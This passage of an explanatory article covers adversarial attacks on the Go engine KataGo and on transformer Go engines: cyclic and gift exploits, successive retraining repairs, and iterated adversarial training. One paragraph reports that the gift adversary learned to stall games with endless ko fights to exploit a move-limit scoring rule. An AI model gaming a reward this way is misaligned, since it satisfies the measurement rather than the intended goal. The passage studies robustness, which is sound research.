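The transformer also developed the cyclic weakness. The original adversary, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits, about as often as the adversary beat ELF OpenGo. The team then trained the adversary further against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, and it won 78% of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at that setting, and found this attack the easiest of the cyclic attacks he copied from the team's new adversaries.

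Training the adversary, including its earlier training against KataGo, took more than four times as much computing as training the transformer. So the experiment shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that an attacker could find it with little effort.

An 11-by-11 position most resembles Wu's own tests. Black is winning, but with 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer correctly favored Black in the original position too, giving White a 6.5% chance.

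The 16-layer transformer misjudged this position, and it was still highly vulnerable on 13-by-13 boards. If its only problem were having too few layers to follow a long ring, it should do much better on small boards, where the distances are shorter. Tseng and colleagues doubt that a few more layers would help, though they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

The adversary trained against the transformer also beat a 10-block convolutional engine trained with the same settings, so the attack doesn't depend on anything peculiar to transformers. Both engines became vulnerable early in training, and got more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. The convolutional engine became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers resist the attack slightly better than convolutional engines of the same strength.

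### Architecture or training data?

The transformer's vulnerability shows that engines don't misjudge rings only because convolutions pass information from point to point. It doesn't refute Wu's account of how KataGo goes wrong. A convolutional network may count liberties twice while a transformer learns a different faulty shortcut, since the same training gives both little reason to learn a rule that works on rings. The two engines also use the same inputs and search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the common cause is either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning more generally, but their experiment can't determine which.

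Architecture may still affect how bad the problem is. ResTNet, a network by another team that mixes convolutions with transformer layers, plays better than a convolutional network of similar size. Tseng and colleagues report that it also does better on a set of cyclic positions but still gets some wrong. Its makers trained it on games played by people and convolutional engines, so it may have learned some of its errors from those games. No one appears to have published a test of cyclic attacks on the transformer networks that the KataGo project released in summer 2026.

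The case for training data as the main cause is stronger. Large rings are rare in self-play, the engine seldom loses when it misjudges one, and two quite different architectures made the same mistake. If a shortage of examples is the main problem, a convolutional engine should improve when its training includes more rings, which the architectural explanation doesn't predict. Two months after KataGo's developers began adding them, Wu reported a dramatic change in how the network judged many of these positions.

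## Did training on cyclic positions repair KataGo?

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers introduced positional adversarial training to make rings less rare in its official self-play run. They started 0.08% of games from positions in which the cyclic exploit was already under way. They wrote the first positions by hand, modelling them on the adversary's strategy, and later added other kinds of ring that online players had found. Tseng and colleagues report that the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

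Apart from the starting position, these are normal self-play games, so the method changes which positions KataGo trains on but not the win signal. The developers had already used it for other rare positions, such as the flying dagger. About 14% of KataGo's self-play games begin from custom positions of some kind. The developers kept the share of cyclic positions small so that KataGo would stay strong in ordinary games.

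### Learning backward from the capture

Two months into the training, Wu wrote in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo's predictions for ring positions were still improving with each new network, although some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn. In RobertJasiek's thread, he warned that most of the improvement was in positions shortly before the capture, so an attacker who made the loss inevitable much earlier could probably still win. He wrote that the learning would have to "propagate backward" to earlier positions over several generations of networks.

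As long as both sides in self-play misjudge a cyclic group, the results of their games reinforce the mistake. But search can find the capture just before it happens, so these late positions are the first to get correct results.

Suppose search reliably looks three moves ahead. The first network to train on rings learns to judge positions up to three moves before the capture. Its search can then recognise a lost ring from six moves away, because three moves of search reach a position the network judges correctly. Games that start six moves away begin to end as they should, and the next network learns from them to judge positions at that distance. The one after that reaches nine moves. Real training is much less tidy, but an adversary can keep winning as long as its traps are deeper than the current network can recognise.

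Nobody knew whether this process would ever finish. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, one member asked whether KataGo might be like an image classifier, a network that labels pictures. Training a classifier on images that fool it protects it against those images, but not against slightly different ones. The member suggested that Go might be easier, because each exploit so far had belonged to a clear category, which an engine could perhaps learn. In that case, the network would need to learn each category only roughly, and search would make up for what it missed.

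A commenter on the LessWrong essay was more pessimistic. If a convolutional network can't learn to recognize rings in general, the commenter suggested, it might learn to guard against them in one corner, lose to an adversary that moves to another corner, and forget how to defend the first while training on the second.

### The first repair, and the first way around it

KataGo's May 2023 network, which had trained on ring positions for five months, learned to beat the original adversary. Wang and colleagues found that it won all 50 games with 32 visits per move. With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate could still be as high as about 7%, but a larger test supports the result. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, the May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. The 2022 network had lost every game under the same conditions, so the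 network itself had improved.

Wang's team then trained the adversary for another 1,155 V100 GPU-days against the retrained networks. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) at 100,000 visits. The second figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 33%. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but the rings were now in the middle of one side of the board instead of a corner.

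This is close to what the pessimistic commenter predicted. KataGo seems to have learned partly what makes a ring unsafe and partly where the old adversary built its rings. But the prediction about forgetting has not come true. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo's December 2023 network never loses to the original adversary. That is probably because the old positions are still part of its training.

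### Attacking a moving target

The December 2023 network was KataGo's strongest at the end of that year. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it needs only 64 visits to play better than any human. It had received about 3.3 times as much training with ring positions as the May 2023 network.

To attack it, the team took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days. They call the result the continuous adversary because its curriculum began with a KataGo network from August 2023 and moved to newer ones over several months as the project released them. It trained mostly against victims with 512 visits or fewer, but it also worked against deeper search, winning 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

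*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes one of the adversary's wins at 65,536 visits. By about move 65, the adversary had outlined a sizable group in the centre. KataGo loosely surrounded this group by move 98 and later closed the ring. KataGo could still have escaped at move 210, for example by connecting on the point where the adversary played next. The adversary captured the ring at move 217.

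The continuous adversary builds almost the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's shapes varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the retraining had blocked many variants of the attack, leaving fewer that worked. So KataGo had become harder to trap, though an adversary that built the right shape could still beat it in most games at 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

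The team also looked for exploits that didn't involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it specialised in rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network for 1,697 GPU-days. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones and then lose much more. This gift adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits.

The trick relies on the superko rule. In this made-up corner, X is the adversary and O is KataGo. The left and bottom edges of each diagram are edges of the board. We assume that X's group has one eye elsewhere and that O surrounds it.

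```
1. before    2. gift      3. capture   4. recapture
X X O O      X X O O      X X O O      X X O O
. O . O      O O . O      . . X O      . O . O
```

On board 1, X's group is dead. If X plays in the corner, KataGo (O) connects its two stones on the bottom row and X can't make a second eye. But KataGo plays in the corner itself, which leaves two of its stones with a single liberty (board 2). X fills that liberty and captures both (board 3). The capturing stone now has only one liberty, but superko forbids KataGo from taking it back, because the resulting position (board 4) would be identical to board 1. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and X then fills the second point on the bottom row. The corner point becomes X's second eye, and the group is alive.

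KataGo can escape if it has a serious threat elsewhere. Once it makes the threat and X answers, the board has changed and the recapture is legal. The attacker therefore has to avoid leaving KataGo such threats.

A sample game on *Positional adversarial training* shows the adversary preparing this over hundreds of moves:

- **Move 24:** KataGo already puts its chance of winning at 98%.
- **Moves 117 and 127:** The adversary places stones inside KataGo's territory that KataGo could capture with correct play.
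- **Move 206:** KataGo offers two stones for the first time. The offer does no harm yet, and KataGo repeats it several times in two parts of the board.
- **Move 263:** The adversary makes one eye at the top, so any further gift there would save its whole group.
- **Moves 344 to 347:** KataGo offers two stones again, the adversary captures them, superko forbids the recapture, and the adversary makes its second eye.
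- **Move 366:** KataGo makes the same mistake on the left, which costs it the game. The adversary wins by 10.5 points.

KataGo had the information it needed to avoid this mistake, because it trained under superko rules and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. Even without superko, the gift would be pointless, because the recapture would only restore the earlier position.

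The adversary wasn't winning simply by searching more than KataGo. It used 600 visits per move, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but when Tseng and colleagues reduced the search of the gift adversary and two others, each still won at least 13% of its games with no search and at least 55% with 64 visits.

The gift attack involves no ring, so Wu's double-counting idea doesn't explain it, and extra training on rings had not removed it. A better and broader explanation is that KataGo can be badly wrong about any kind of position that its training games rarely test. Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the gift attack. The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 network, even at 4 visits, but Wu thinks this is because it had specialised in steering the December 2023 network into the trap.

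It is a weaker exploit than the cyclic attack. In the games so far, the rescue of the dead group comes only a few moves after the gift, so a deeper search finds the problem, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. In the cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

To save time when training the gift adversary, the team ended games after 900 moves on a full-size board and scored the board as it stood. The adversary also learned to prolong games with endless ko fights until they reached this limit, which could reward it for positions it would have lost if play had continued. The team started counting these games as losses, and the share that hit the limit fell from 59% to 22%. It dropped to zero only after they made the penalty larger than for any ordinary loss.

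### The second repair

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the continuous and gift adversaries to its training. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, lost all 200 games. The continuous adversary's win rate also fell faster than the original adversary's had after the first repair, when the large drop took several hundred million training steps.

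Tseng and colleagues then took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They call it the big adversary because its rings are larger than before and oblong. They stopped training while its win rate was still rising because games against a victim with so much search had come to require a lot of compute.

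This table shows the successive attacks. "New training" is the training each adversary needed beyond that of the version it started from, and "total" includes the earlier version's training.

| KataGo network | Adversary | New training (GPU-days) | Total, as share of KataGo's training | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original | 2,223 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | Original, trained further | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096; 17.5% at 100,000 |
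| December 2023 | Gift | 1,697 | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| December 2023 | Continuous | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | Big | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |

These shares use Tseng and colleagues' estimates of KataGo's training compute, which are higher than Wang and colleagues' estimates. The original adversary's share is therefore 10% here instead of the 14% given earlier.

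The adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 75% over the three retrained networks, but this doesn't show that the retraining made KataGo worse. The adversaries differed in curriculum and amount of training, and some happened to settle on a more effective kind of ring. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the big adversary wins 35% of games and the continuous adversary 27%, although the big adversary had much less training. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary's long curriculum slowed it down, and that it happened to find a narrow version of the attack that was hard to improve.

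*Beyond the Board*, the team's summary on LessWrong, says that the new attacks on defended systems took more computing than those against an undefended KataGo. This is true of the cyclic adversaries if we count all their training, and they still won less often than the original had. The gift adversary took less computing, about 1,860 GPU-days in total, but it wins reliably only when KataGo searches much less. Someone who already had the 2023 adversary could use another 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computing used to train the May 2024 network, to beat that network in three games out of four.

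The retrained networks also fail Tseng and colleagues' test of human robustness. An amateur who took over at the right moment could save almost all of these games by capturing the group inside the ring in time or by not offering the gift. More search helps KataGo, but it needs a larger increase to beat the strongest cyclic adversaries than to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

So far, the evidence supports the comparison with image classifiers better than the hope that KataGo would learn to recognize cyclic groups in general. Each repair took fairly little training and worked well against the attacks the developers had included, but KataGo still misjudged rings of a different size, shape or position. To a human, these are small variations on one idea, and someone who can defend against one can defend against them all.

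### People can still copy the attacks

Pelrine also studied the new adversaries' games and tried their methods on the December 2023 network, again without computer help during play. *Positional adversarial training* reports a win with each method.

| Method | KataGo's visits | Date of win | Earlier attempts at that setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 1 (no search) | March 2024 | Some failed; no number given |
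| Continuous | 512 | May 2024 | More than 20 failed |
| Big | 4,096 | July 2024 | Two failed |

The gift attack was easy to set up, but it was hard to keep the score close enough for the gift to decide the game. In the game Pelrine won, he prepared three groups that the gift could save, and KataGo saved two of them. At 256 and 512 visits, he again built the right shapes, but KataGo never offered the stones. He and his colleagues think the attack works only if the search rates the gift highly without exploring that part of the board enough to see what follows. A person probably can't balance the rest of the board as precisely as this requires, though a program can.

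The continuous method was the hardest. Pelrine reproduced the distinctive shape inside the ring, but in many games KataGo still responded to the danger in time. He finally won with a double threat at move 277, when he threatened to cut off the tail of KataGo's ring while also filling one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail, which gained him a lot but not enough to win. It could still have saved the ring by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere and lost the game. KataGo also chose the wrong move at this point when the team gave it 4,096 visits.

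The big method was much easier. Pelrine aimed for a large ring and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to detect the danger early. At move 232, KataGo could have forced a seki, in which neither side could safely capture the other, and then had time to save itself. It missed this, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

The wins at 512 and 4,096 visits were against clearly superhuman play, while the gift win came against a network without search. Pelrine seems to have found the retrained KataGo harder to beat than the engines of early 2023, since he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot then. But these are single wins by a strong amateur who knew the attack well, and all were against the December 2023 network. He played that network even with the big method, which the adversary had learned against the May 2024 network, so that he could compare the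 three methods. The team reports no human win against the May 2024 network.

### KataGo's networks since May 2024

Even the last of these tests didn't cover KataGo's strongest network. In May 2024, the project began releasing larger, stronger networks with 28 blocks, but Tseng and colleagues didn't attack them, because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run them without more engineering work.

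KataGo's training has continued since then. The release notes for KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), which run up to May 2026, list many new features but no test against cyclic or gift attacks. One experimental feature from October 2025 is useful mainly for analysing games. If a user steps through a line until KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, the engine can retain that result when the user steps back to an earlier position. This might help with cyclic positions, but only after someone has led KataGo to the right line, and the feature was off by default when the project introduced it.

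No one appears to have published an attack trained against any KataGo network newer than May 2024, including the 2026 transformers, so the exploitability of today's networks is unmeasured. Both repairs stopped the known adversaries but failed against new ones, so another new adversary would probably succeed, though it may need more compute after two more years of KataGo training.

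## Can repeated rounds of attack and defence make the engine robust?

KataGo's developers added new kinds of ring to its training only after someone found that the engine misjudged them. Tseng and colleagues tried to anticipate new attacks with iterated adversarial training, in which an adversary and a victim take turns learning. They hoped to continue until no new attacks remained. After nine rounds, the victim could beat every adversary it had trained against. But the next adversary won 59% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits, and 42% when it used 65,536.

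### How the rounds work

The 2022 network is the starting victim, $v_0$, and the original cyclic adversary is the starting adversary, $a_0$. In round $n$, the victim $v_{n-1}$ first trains against a frozen copy of $a_{n-1}$ and becomes $v_n$. Then $a_{n-1}$ trains by victim-play against a frozen copy of $v_n$ and becomes $a_n$. There are nine rounds. No victim trains against $a_9$, so the games between $a_9$ and $v_9$ test the defence.

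During the defence step, the victim plays 18% of its games against the adversary and 82% against itself, to preserve its general strength. It learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary. The adversary games therefore supply about 18 / (18 + 2 × 82), or 10%, of the training data. Tseng and colleagues chose this share after trying several. The network often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play made up 80% of the data or less, and it learned the defence more slowly when self-play made up 95% or more.

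The team stopped each defence step when the victim's win rate levelled off. An attack step ended when the adversary won most games against a victim with a chosen number of visits, or when it used up its compute budget. The targets became less ambitious as training slowed down. In the first two rounds, the adversary trained against victims with up to 1,024 visits. In the third, the team stopped once the adversary won 75% of games at 256 visits. From the sixth round on, they planned about 250 million training steps per attack, however well the adversary was doing, though they trained $a_9$ for much longer.

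In KataGo's official retraining, KataGo plays both sides even in games that start from ring positions, so a mistake that both sides make may go unpunished. The adversary in the iterated method has learned to capture the ring, so a victim that neglects it usually loses. The iterated method doesn't require anyone to recognise the pattern or write out positions by hand, but the players need a whole game to reach a situation that a hand-made position provides at once.

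Tseng's team also accepted a larger loss of ordinary strength than KataGo's developers would accept. At 4,096 visits, $v_9$ is about 107 Elo points weaker than the 2022 network, which won 66% of the games between them. $v_9$ is still far stronger than any human.

### The victim remembers old attacks but loses to new ones

With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training against. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary plays bad Go. In the first round, the victim's win rate stopped improving after 14 GPU-days, but the team continued training to 61 GPU-days in the hope of a perfect record. The victims remained weak with very little search. At the end of its training, $v_9$ won about 97% of games against $a_8$ at 300 visits, but only 74% at 8 visits.

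With 16 visits or more, each victim usually beat all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest. The victim's training window, about 68 million positions at the start, was large enough to hold the games from every earlier defence step. This accidentally gave the victim something like the record of past opponents in fictitious play. The adversaries also beat the earlier victims, even though their own window kept no games from previous rounds. The two sides therefore did not go around in circles as in rock-paper-scissors.

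The defence therefore failed because there were still new attacks to find, not because the victim forgot old ones. The final adversary, $a_9$, trained only against victims using up to 512 visits, yet it wins 42% of games when the victim uses 65,536 visits.

In the conference version of their paper, published at AAAI in 2025, Tseng and colleagues also say that $a_9$ beats $v_9$ in 90% of games, but they don't give the number of visits. It must be below 4,096, where they report a 59% win rate. It is probably 512, which is the highest number $a_9$ faced in training and the number they use for their other two attacks on $v_9$.

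### Attacking only the finished engine

The adversary $a_9$ had an advantage that an outside attacker would lack, because it descended from adversaries that had trained against all the earlier victims. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries against $v_9$ without using any victim from the intermediate rounds.

They call one of these the atari adversary. A stone or group is in atari if it has one liberty left, so the opponent can capture it on the next move, and this adversary leaves many of its own stones in atari. It started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet attack rings, but it still learned a cyclic attack. It gets the victim to build a large ring that includes several bamboo joints, which normally connect stones reliably. In this diagram, X is the victim and O is the adversary, and the ring continues to the left and right.

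```
O O O O O
X X a X X
X X b X X
O O O O O
```

If the adversary plays a or b, the victim can play the other and keep its stones connected. But the exchange fills both points, which were liberties of the ring. If the ring has only one other liberty, the adversary takes it and captures everything. The victim should capture one of the stones in atari to give the ring more liberties, but it connects at the joint instead and loses the ring.

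The other new adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary and needed only 211 more GPU-days of training. The team calls it the stall adversary because it passes on its first few moves. When it passes as Black, the victim could pass too and win by komi, but one of KataGo's standard settings prevents this. Turning the setting off defeats the attack when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think an adversary trained with the setting off would probably have found another cyclic attack.

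| Adversary | Victim | Total training (GPU-days) | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2022 network | 2,223 | No figure given | 97% |
| Atari | $v_9$ | 1,401 | 81% | 4% |
| Stall | $v_9$ | 2,434 | 91% | 5% |
| $a_9$ | $v_9$ | 7,337 | Probably 90% | 59% |

The atari adversary used less than 5% as much compute as $v_9$. The total for $v_9$, 28,296 GPU-days, includes training all the adversaries it learned from. If we count only the 2022 network and the nine defence steps, the figure is still only about 6.4%.

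After 500 GPU-days of training, the atari adversary was winning over 60% of games against a victim with 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the 2022 network, so iterated training seems to have given little protection against a fresh attack at this level of search. It helped much more at 4,096 visits, where the stall adversary won 5% of games, compared with 97% for the original adversary, despite having slightly more training in total.

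This doesn't show that an outsider needs close to $a_9$'s 7,337 GPU-days to beat $v_9$ at high visits. Tseng and colleagues found it hard to predict when an attack would start working. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly learned a method that worked against deep search. The atari adversary had stalled when the team stopped training it, and more training might have led to a similar jump or to nothing.

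The adversary's starting point also matters. When the team started one from a copy of the 2022 network, its win rate against that network did not improve in 50 million training steps.

### Nine versions of the same trap

All nine adversaries in the loop captured rings, but the rings differed in size and position, and the group inside them varied even more. This table shows how the attacks changed and what resources each round used.

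| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most victim visits in attack training | Typical attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Very large group inside |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Smaller ring, nearer the centre |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Small group inside, at the edge of the adversary's territory |
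| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | As in round 4, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Little change |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Group inside with one to three kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Group inside, usually with one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Small diamond of stones inside |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | | |

The adversary also changed how it built the ring. In most rounds it placed the inner group early and let the victim surround it. In rounds 4 to 6 it first claimed an area, then let the victim enter it and cut off a group at the edge.

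These differences hardly matter to a human player, because the same defence works against every version. The group inside the ring has few liberties and cannot be defended well, so the ring's owner can capture it first.

Some of what the victims learned carried over to other rings. Their results against the continuous adversary, which had trained against KataGo's December 2023 network, improved from $v_0$ to $v_4$ but then stopped improving, even though the victims trained against five more adversaries. The continuous adversary wins only 5% of its games against $v_9$.

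KataGo's official retraining doesn't protect it well against the attacks on $v_9$. The attacker $a_9$ never trained against the December 2023 network, but beats it in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two networks had trained on different collections of rings, but both were vulnerable to the small diamond.

### Why finding attacks is the expensive part

Attack training took 5,114 GPU-days and defence training took 282, a ratio of about 18 to 1. In round 4, the team tried starting the adversary against an intermediate version of the victim, and later concluded that skipping this could have saved 420 GPU-days. The attack total counts round 1 as 238 GPU-days, which is an estimate of what the attack would have needed with better settings; the actual run used 703. Neither correction would change the ratio much.

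Defence takes little compute because the victim already plays Go extremely well and its games against the adversary repeatedly expose its mistakes. The adversary has to discover a mistake by trial and error and learn to steer whole games towards it. When it succeeds, it moves on to a victim that searches more, so every game takes more compute. The team suggests saving compute by using smaller boards, but no smaller than 13 by 13, because the attacks often stop working below that size.

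The compute needed for each attack limits how many kinds of attack the victim can learn from. Each round produces one adversary, which usually settles on one kind of ring. An attack in the loop takes 568 GPU-days on average, so a hundred would take about 57,000, more than the entire training of KataGo's May 2024 network. The defence steps for those hundred rounds would take only about 3,100.

The budget also made the attacks weaker. In rounds 5 to 8, the adversaries trained against victims with at most 64 visits, and some had little success even against victims with 16. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a victim may not learn much from such opponents. They don't think $v_5$, $v_6$ or $v_8$ was especially robust, because $a_9$ can beat every victim even at 4,096 visits. More likely, the adversaries in those rounds got stuck improving the first method that worked a little.

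For the loop to work, the victim needs to face more attacks or learn more from each one. The team suggests looking for ways to train varied adversaries with less compute. They also mention latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal activations rather than its input and trains it to give the right answer anyway. This might expose weaknesses without needing a complete game to demonstrate each one. They didn't test it on Go.

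### Is this one weakness or thousands?

David Wu, who posts on LessWrong as polytope, gave a different explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board* in June 2024. He considers the ring attacks variants of one problem and warns against drawing strong conclusions from which version an adversary learns. Once an adversary has found a kind of ring that works, it gains little by looking for others.

Wu points out that rings can differ in many ways. A ring can be large or small and can have no eye, a small eye or a large one. The group inside can be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing against groups outside, trying to make eyes, or both. Kos, loose connections and another ring inside the first can also affect the outcome. Just ten such features with two values each would combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. The nine adversaries that the victims trained against, $a_0$ to $a_8$, could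 expose them to only a few of these combinations.

Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, and some are difficult even for professionals. But self-play produces ordinary races constantly, so engines get plenty of practice. Wu thinks that too little of what they learn transfers to races involving rings, which self-play rarely produces. The network therefore still makes many separate errors, some of them in positions that people find simple.

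Tseng and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from much the same facts. They argue that KataGo fails to represent a shape that amateurs easily learn, even after training on many examples, and that making an engine robust will probably require significant design changes. They were more hopeful in an earlier version of their paper, where they suggested that because any fixed attack is easy to defend against, training on a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go engine.

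The main disagreement is about what to conclude from nine failed repairs. If a network has to learn each type of ring more or less separately, as Wu's account suggests, nine rounds were probably too few, and training on a much broader collection of rings might work. But people don't need hundreds of examples, because they count the liberties and capture the group inside. An engine that could learn this general method would need far less training data.

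The improvement up to $v_4$ shows that some learning does transfer between rings, but it stopped there, so it is doubtful that more rounds of the same kind would be enough. A stronger test would be to train a network on many automatically generated kinds of ring, then try it on kinds left out of training. If it still misjudged those, Tseng and colleagues' case for a new design would be much stronger.

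Wu agrees that the gift attack is different. KataGo's predictions for those positions hardly differ when he changes the superko rule, so the network does not seem to take account of the rule's effect there. Similar shapes occur fairly often in normal games after a different order of moves, where the gift is harmless. His best guess is that the network has learned from these harmless cases and evaluates positions the same way when superko reverses the result.

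### Other ways to train

Tseng and colleagues also suggest replacing the training method itself. One candidate is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. It keeps a population of players and measures how each does against every other. It then finds the equilibrium mixture of the population and trains a new player against it:

$$\pi_{k+1} \approx \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sigma_j\,u(\pi,\pi_j)$$

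Here $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_k$ are the players so far, $\sigma_j$ is the share of player $j$ in the mixture, and $u$ is the average result. The new player joins the population and the process repeats.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population with only Rock first adds Paper. Paper beats Rock, so the equilibrium mixture becomes all Paper, and the best reply is Scissors. Once all three are in the population, the equilibrium gives each a one-third share, and no new player can beat that mixture on average. In Go, a program that captures rings could join the population despite losing to most good players, as long as it beat the current mixture. The engine would then have to keep learning to deal with it.

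But PSRO has to train a new best reply in every round, which was the step that took the most compute in the iterated method. PSRO would help only if the mixture produced more varied attacks or if training the replies took much less compute.

Another candidate is DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues developed in 2022 for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. According to Tseng and colleagues, its game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than that of Go. DeepNash learns by self-play without search and changes the reward to discourage players from chasing each other in circles. For a learner's move $a$ and an opponent's move $b$, the modified reward is

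$$r'(a,b) = r(a,b) - \eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} + \eta\log\frac{\mu(b)}{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}$$

where $\pi$ and $\mu$ are the two players' strategies, the versions marked "ref" are fixed reference strategies, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. A player pays a penalty for choosing a move more often than its reference does.

Suppose the reference in rock-paper-scissors plays each move a third of the time. A learner that plays Paper 90% of the time loses about 0.99$\eta$ each time it plays Paper, because 0.9 is 2.7 times a third and $\log 2.7$ is about 0.99. The penalty makes both players settle on a strategy instead of switching endlessly between moves. These strategies become the new references, and repeating the process brings the players closer to an equilibrium.

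It isn't clear that DeepNash's method would help with cyclic groups. The players in the nine rounds weren't cycling back to earlier strategies, and perfect play in Go doesn't require mixing strategies. The method might still help if its penalty kept the players trying more unusual moves, which would lead to more varied positions, but it wasn't designed to search for rare positions.

Tseng and colleagues' third suggestion is a defence that changes during an attack. Victim-play needs a very large number of games against an unchanging victim. The operator of an online engine could watch for repeated attempts at the same trick and retrain the network before the adversary perfected the trick. Defence training takes little enough compute to make this plausible. The continuous adversary kept up with several months of new KataGo networks, but it began to fail once they trained on its attacks.

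But an operator can't update a copy that someone has already downloaded, so an attacker could train against that copy in private and use the resulting attack against the online engine.

In the January 2025 version of their paper, Tseng and colleagues still list PSRO, DeepNash and a continually updated defence as future work, and they report no test of any of them on a Go engine as strong as KataGo.

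## Does an unambiguous reward guarantee competence in unfamiliar positions?

Go's win signal is about as clean as a reward can be. A program computes it from the rules, and no clever play can talk that program into a wrong count. This suggests an argument that such a reward should produce competence everywhere:

1. The win signal is never wrong about who won a finished game.
2. The engine has learned from this signal until it plays far better than any human.
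3. The signal applies to every position, because play from any position ends with a winner.
4. Therefore the engine plays competently in every position.

All three premises are true of KataGo, yet its cyclic weakness shows that the conclusion is false. The argument fails because premise 2 describes average results over the positions that self-play and ordinary matches produce, while the conclusion is about each position, including those that almost never arise.

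### Wrong reward, missing experience or bad generalisation?

An engine could play badly in an unfamiliar position because its reward was wrong, so it learned to do something its makers didn't want. The reward could also be right, but no training game reached such a position. Or the engine could have received the right reward in a few such positions and learned a rule from them that fails in the rest. The first failure calls for a new reward, the second for more varied games, and the third for a way to learn more from each game.

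KataGo's reward did not cause the weakness. The only part that might have is the small bonus for winning by more points, which never exceeds 0.4 in either direction at its later setting. A win is therefore always worth at least 0.6 and a loss at most −0.6, so no margin could make losing the better result. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo have no such bonus and also misjudge cyclic groups. Even better evidence comes from the adversary, which trained on the same win signal as KataGo and learned to capture the cyclic groups that KataGo fails to defend. The two networks learned to treat these groups differently mainly because they had played different games.

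The pass attack is closer to a case of wrong reward, because the computer's scoring differs from what human players want. Gleave and colleagues note that KataGo has no information about how humans play, and call it largely a lucky coincidence that the flaw does no harm under human rules. But KataGo also failed by the standard it was trained on, since it lost under the same rules that determined its reward.

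KataGo's value head learns to predict who will win when KataGo plays both sides, which may not be who would win with best play. A correct result can therefore train it to misjudge a position, as happens when neither copy of KataGo attacks a vulnerable ring. Premise 1 is about finished games, and it doesn't imply that the win signal correctly evaluates every earlier position.

Before December 2022, missing experience and bad generalisation both contributed to the weakness. Vulnerable rings were rare in self-play, and KataGo applied a rule to them that worked for other groups. Since then, a steady share of KataGo's games has provided results from ring positions, but new adversaries still beat it with rings of other shapes. Bad generalisation is therefore the better explanation for the retrained networks' weakness. Tseng and colleagues identify the same two gaps in their results: too little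 diversity in training and defences that don't generalise efficiently.

The gift attack is a particularly clear case of bad generalisation, if Wu is right that KataGo learned from similar shapes in which the gift was harmless.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes what this implies about concepts as the most surprising part. Go has few concepts, and liberties and living groups are among the first a player learns. The author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors understood them, but the engines seem to have learned something similar that was good enough for training.

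In the liberty-counting example, a correct count and the running totals give the same answer for every group that doesn't form a ring. Both rules therefore earn the same reward in games without rings, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Which rule the network learns then depends on which is easier to learn.

### A toy calculation

An engine can have a very low average error and still be badly wrong about a rare kind of position. Let $q_k$ be the share of self-play games that contain positions of kind $k$, and $\ell_k$ the engine's average forecast error in those games. If we sort the games so that each belongs to one kind, training reduces the total

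$$L = \sum_k q_k\,\ell_k$$

Errors are never negative, so a given total $L$ guarantees only that $\ell_k \le L/q_k$. This limit is strict for common kinds of position, where $q_k$ is large, but allows large errors on rare ones.

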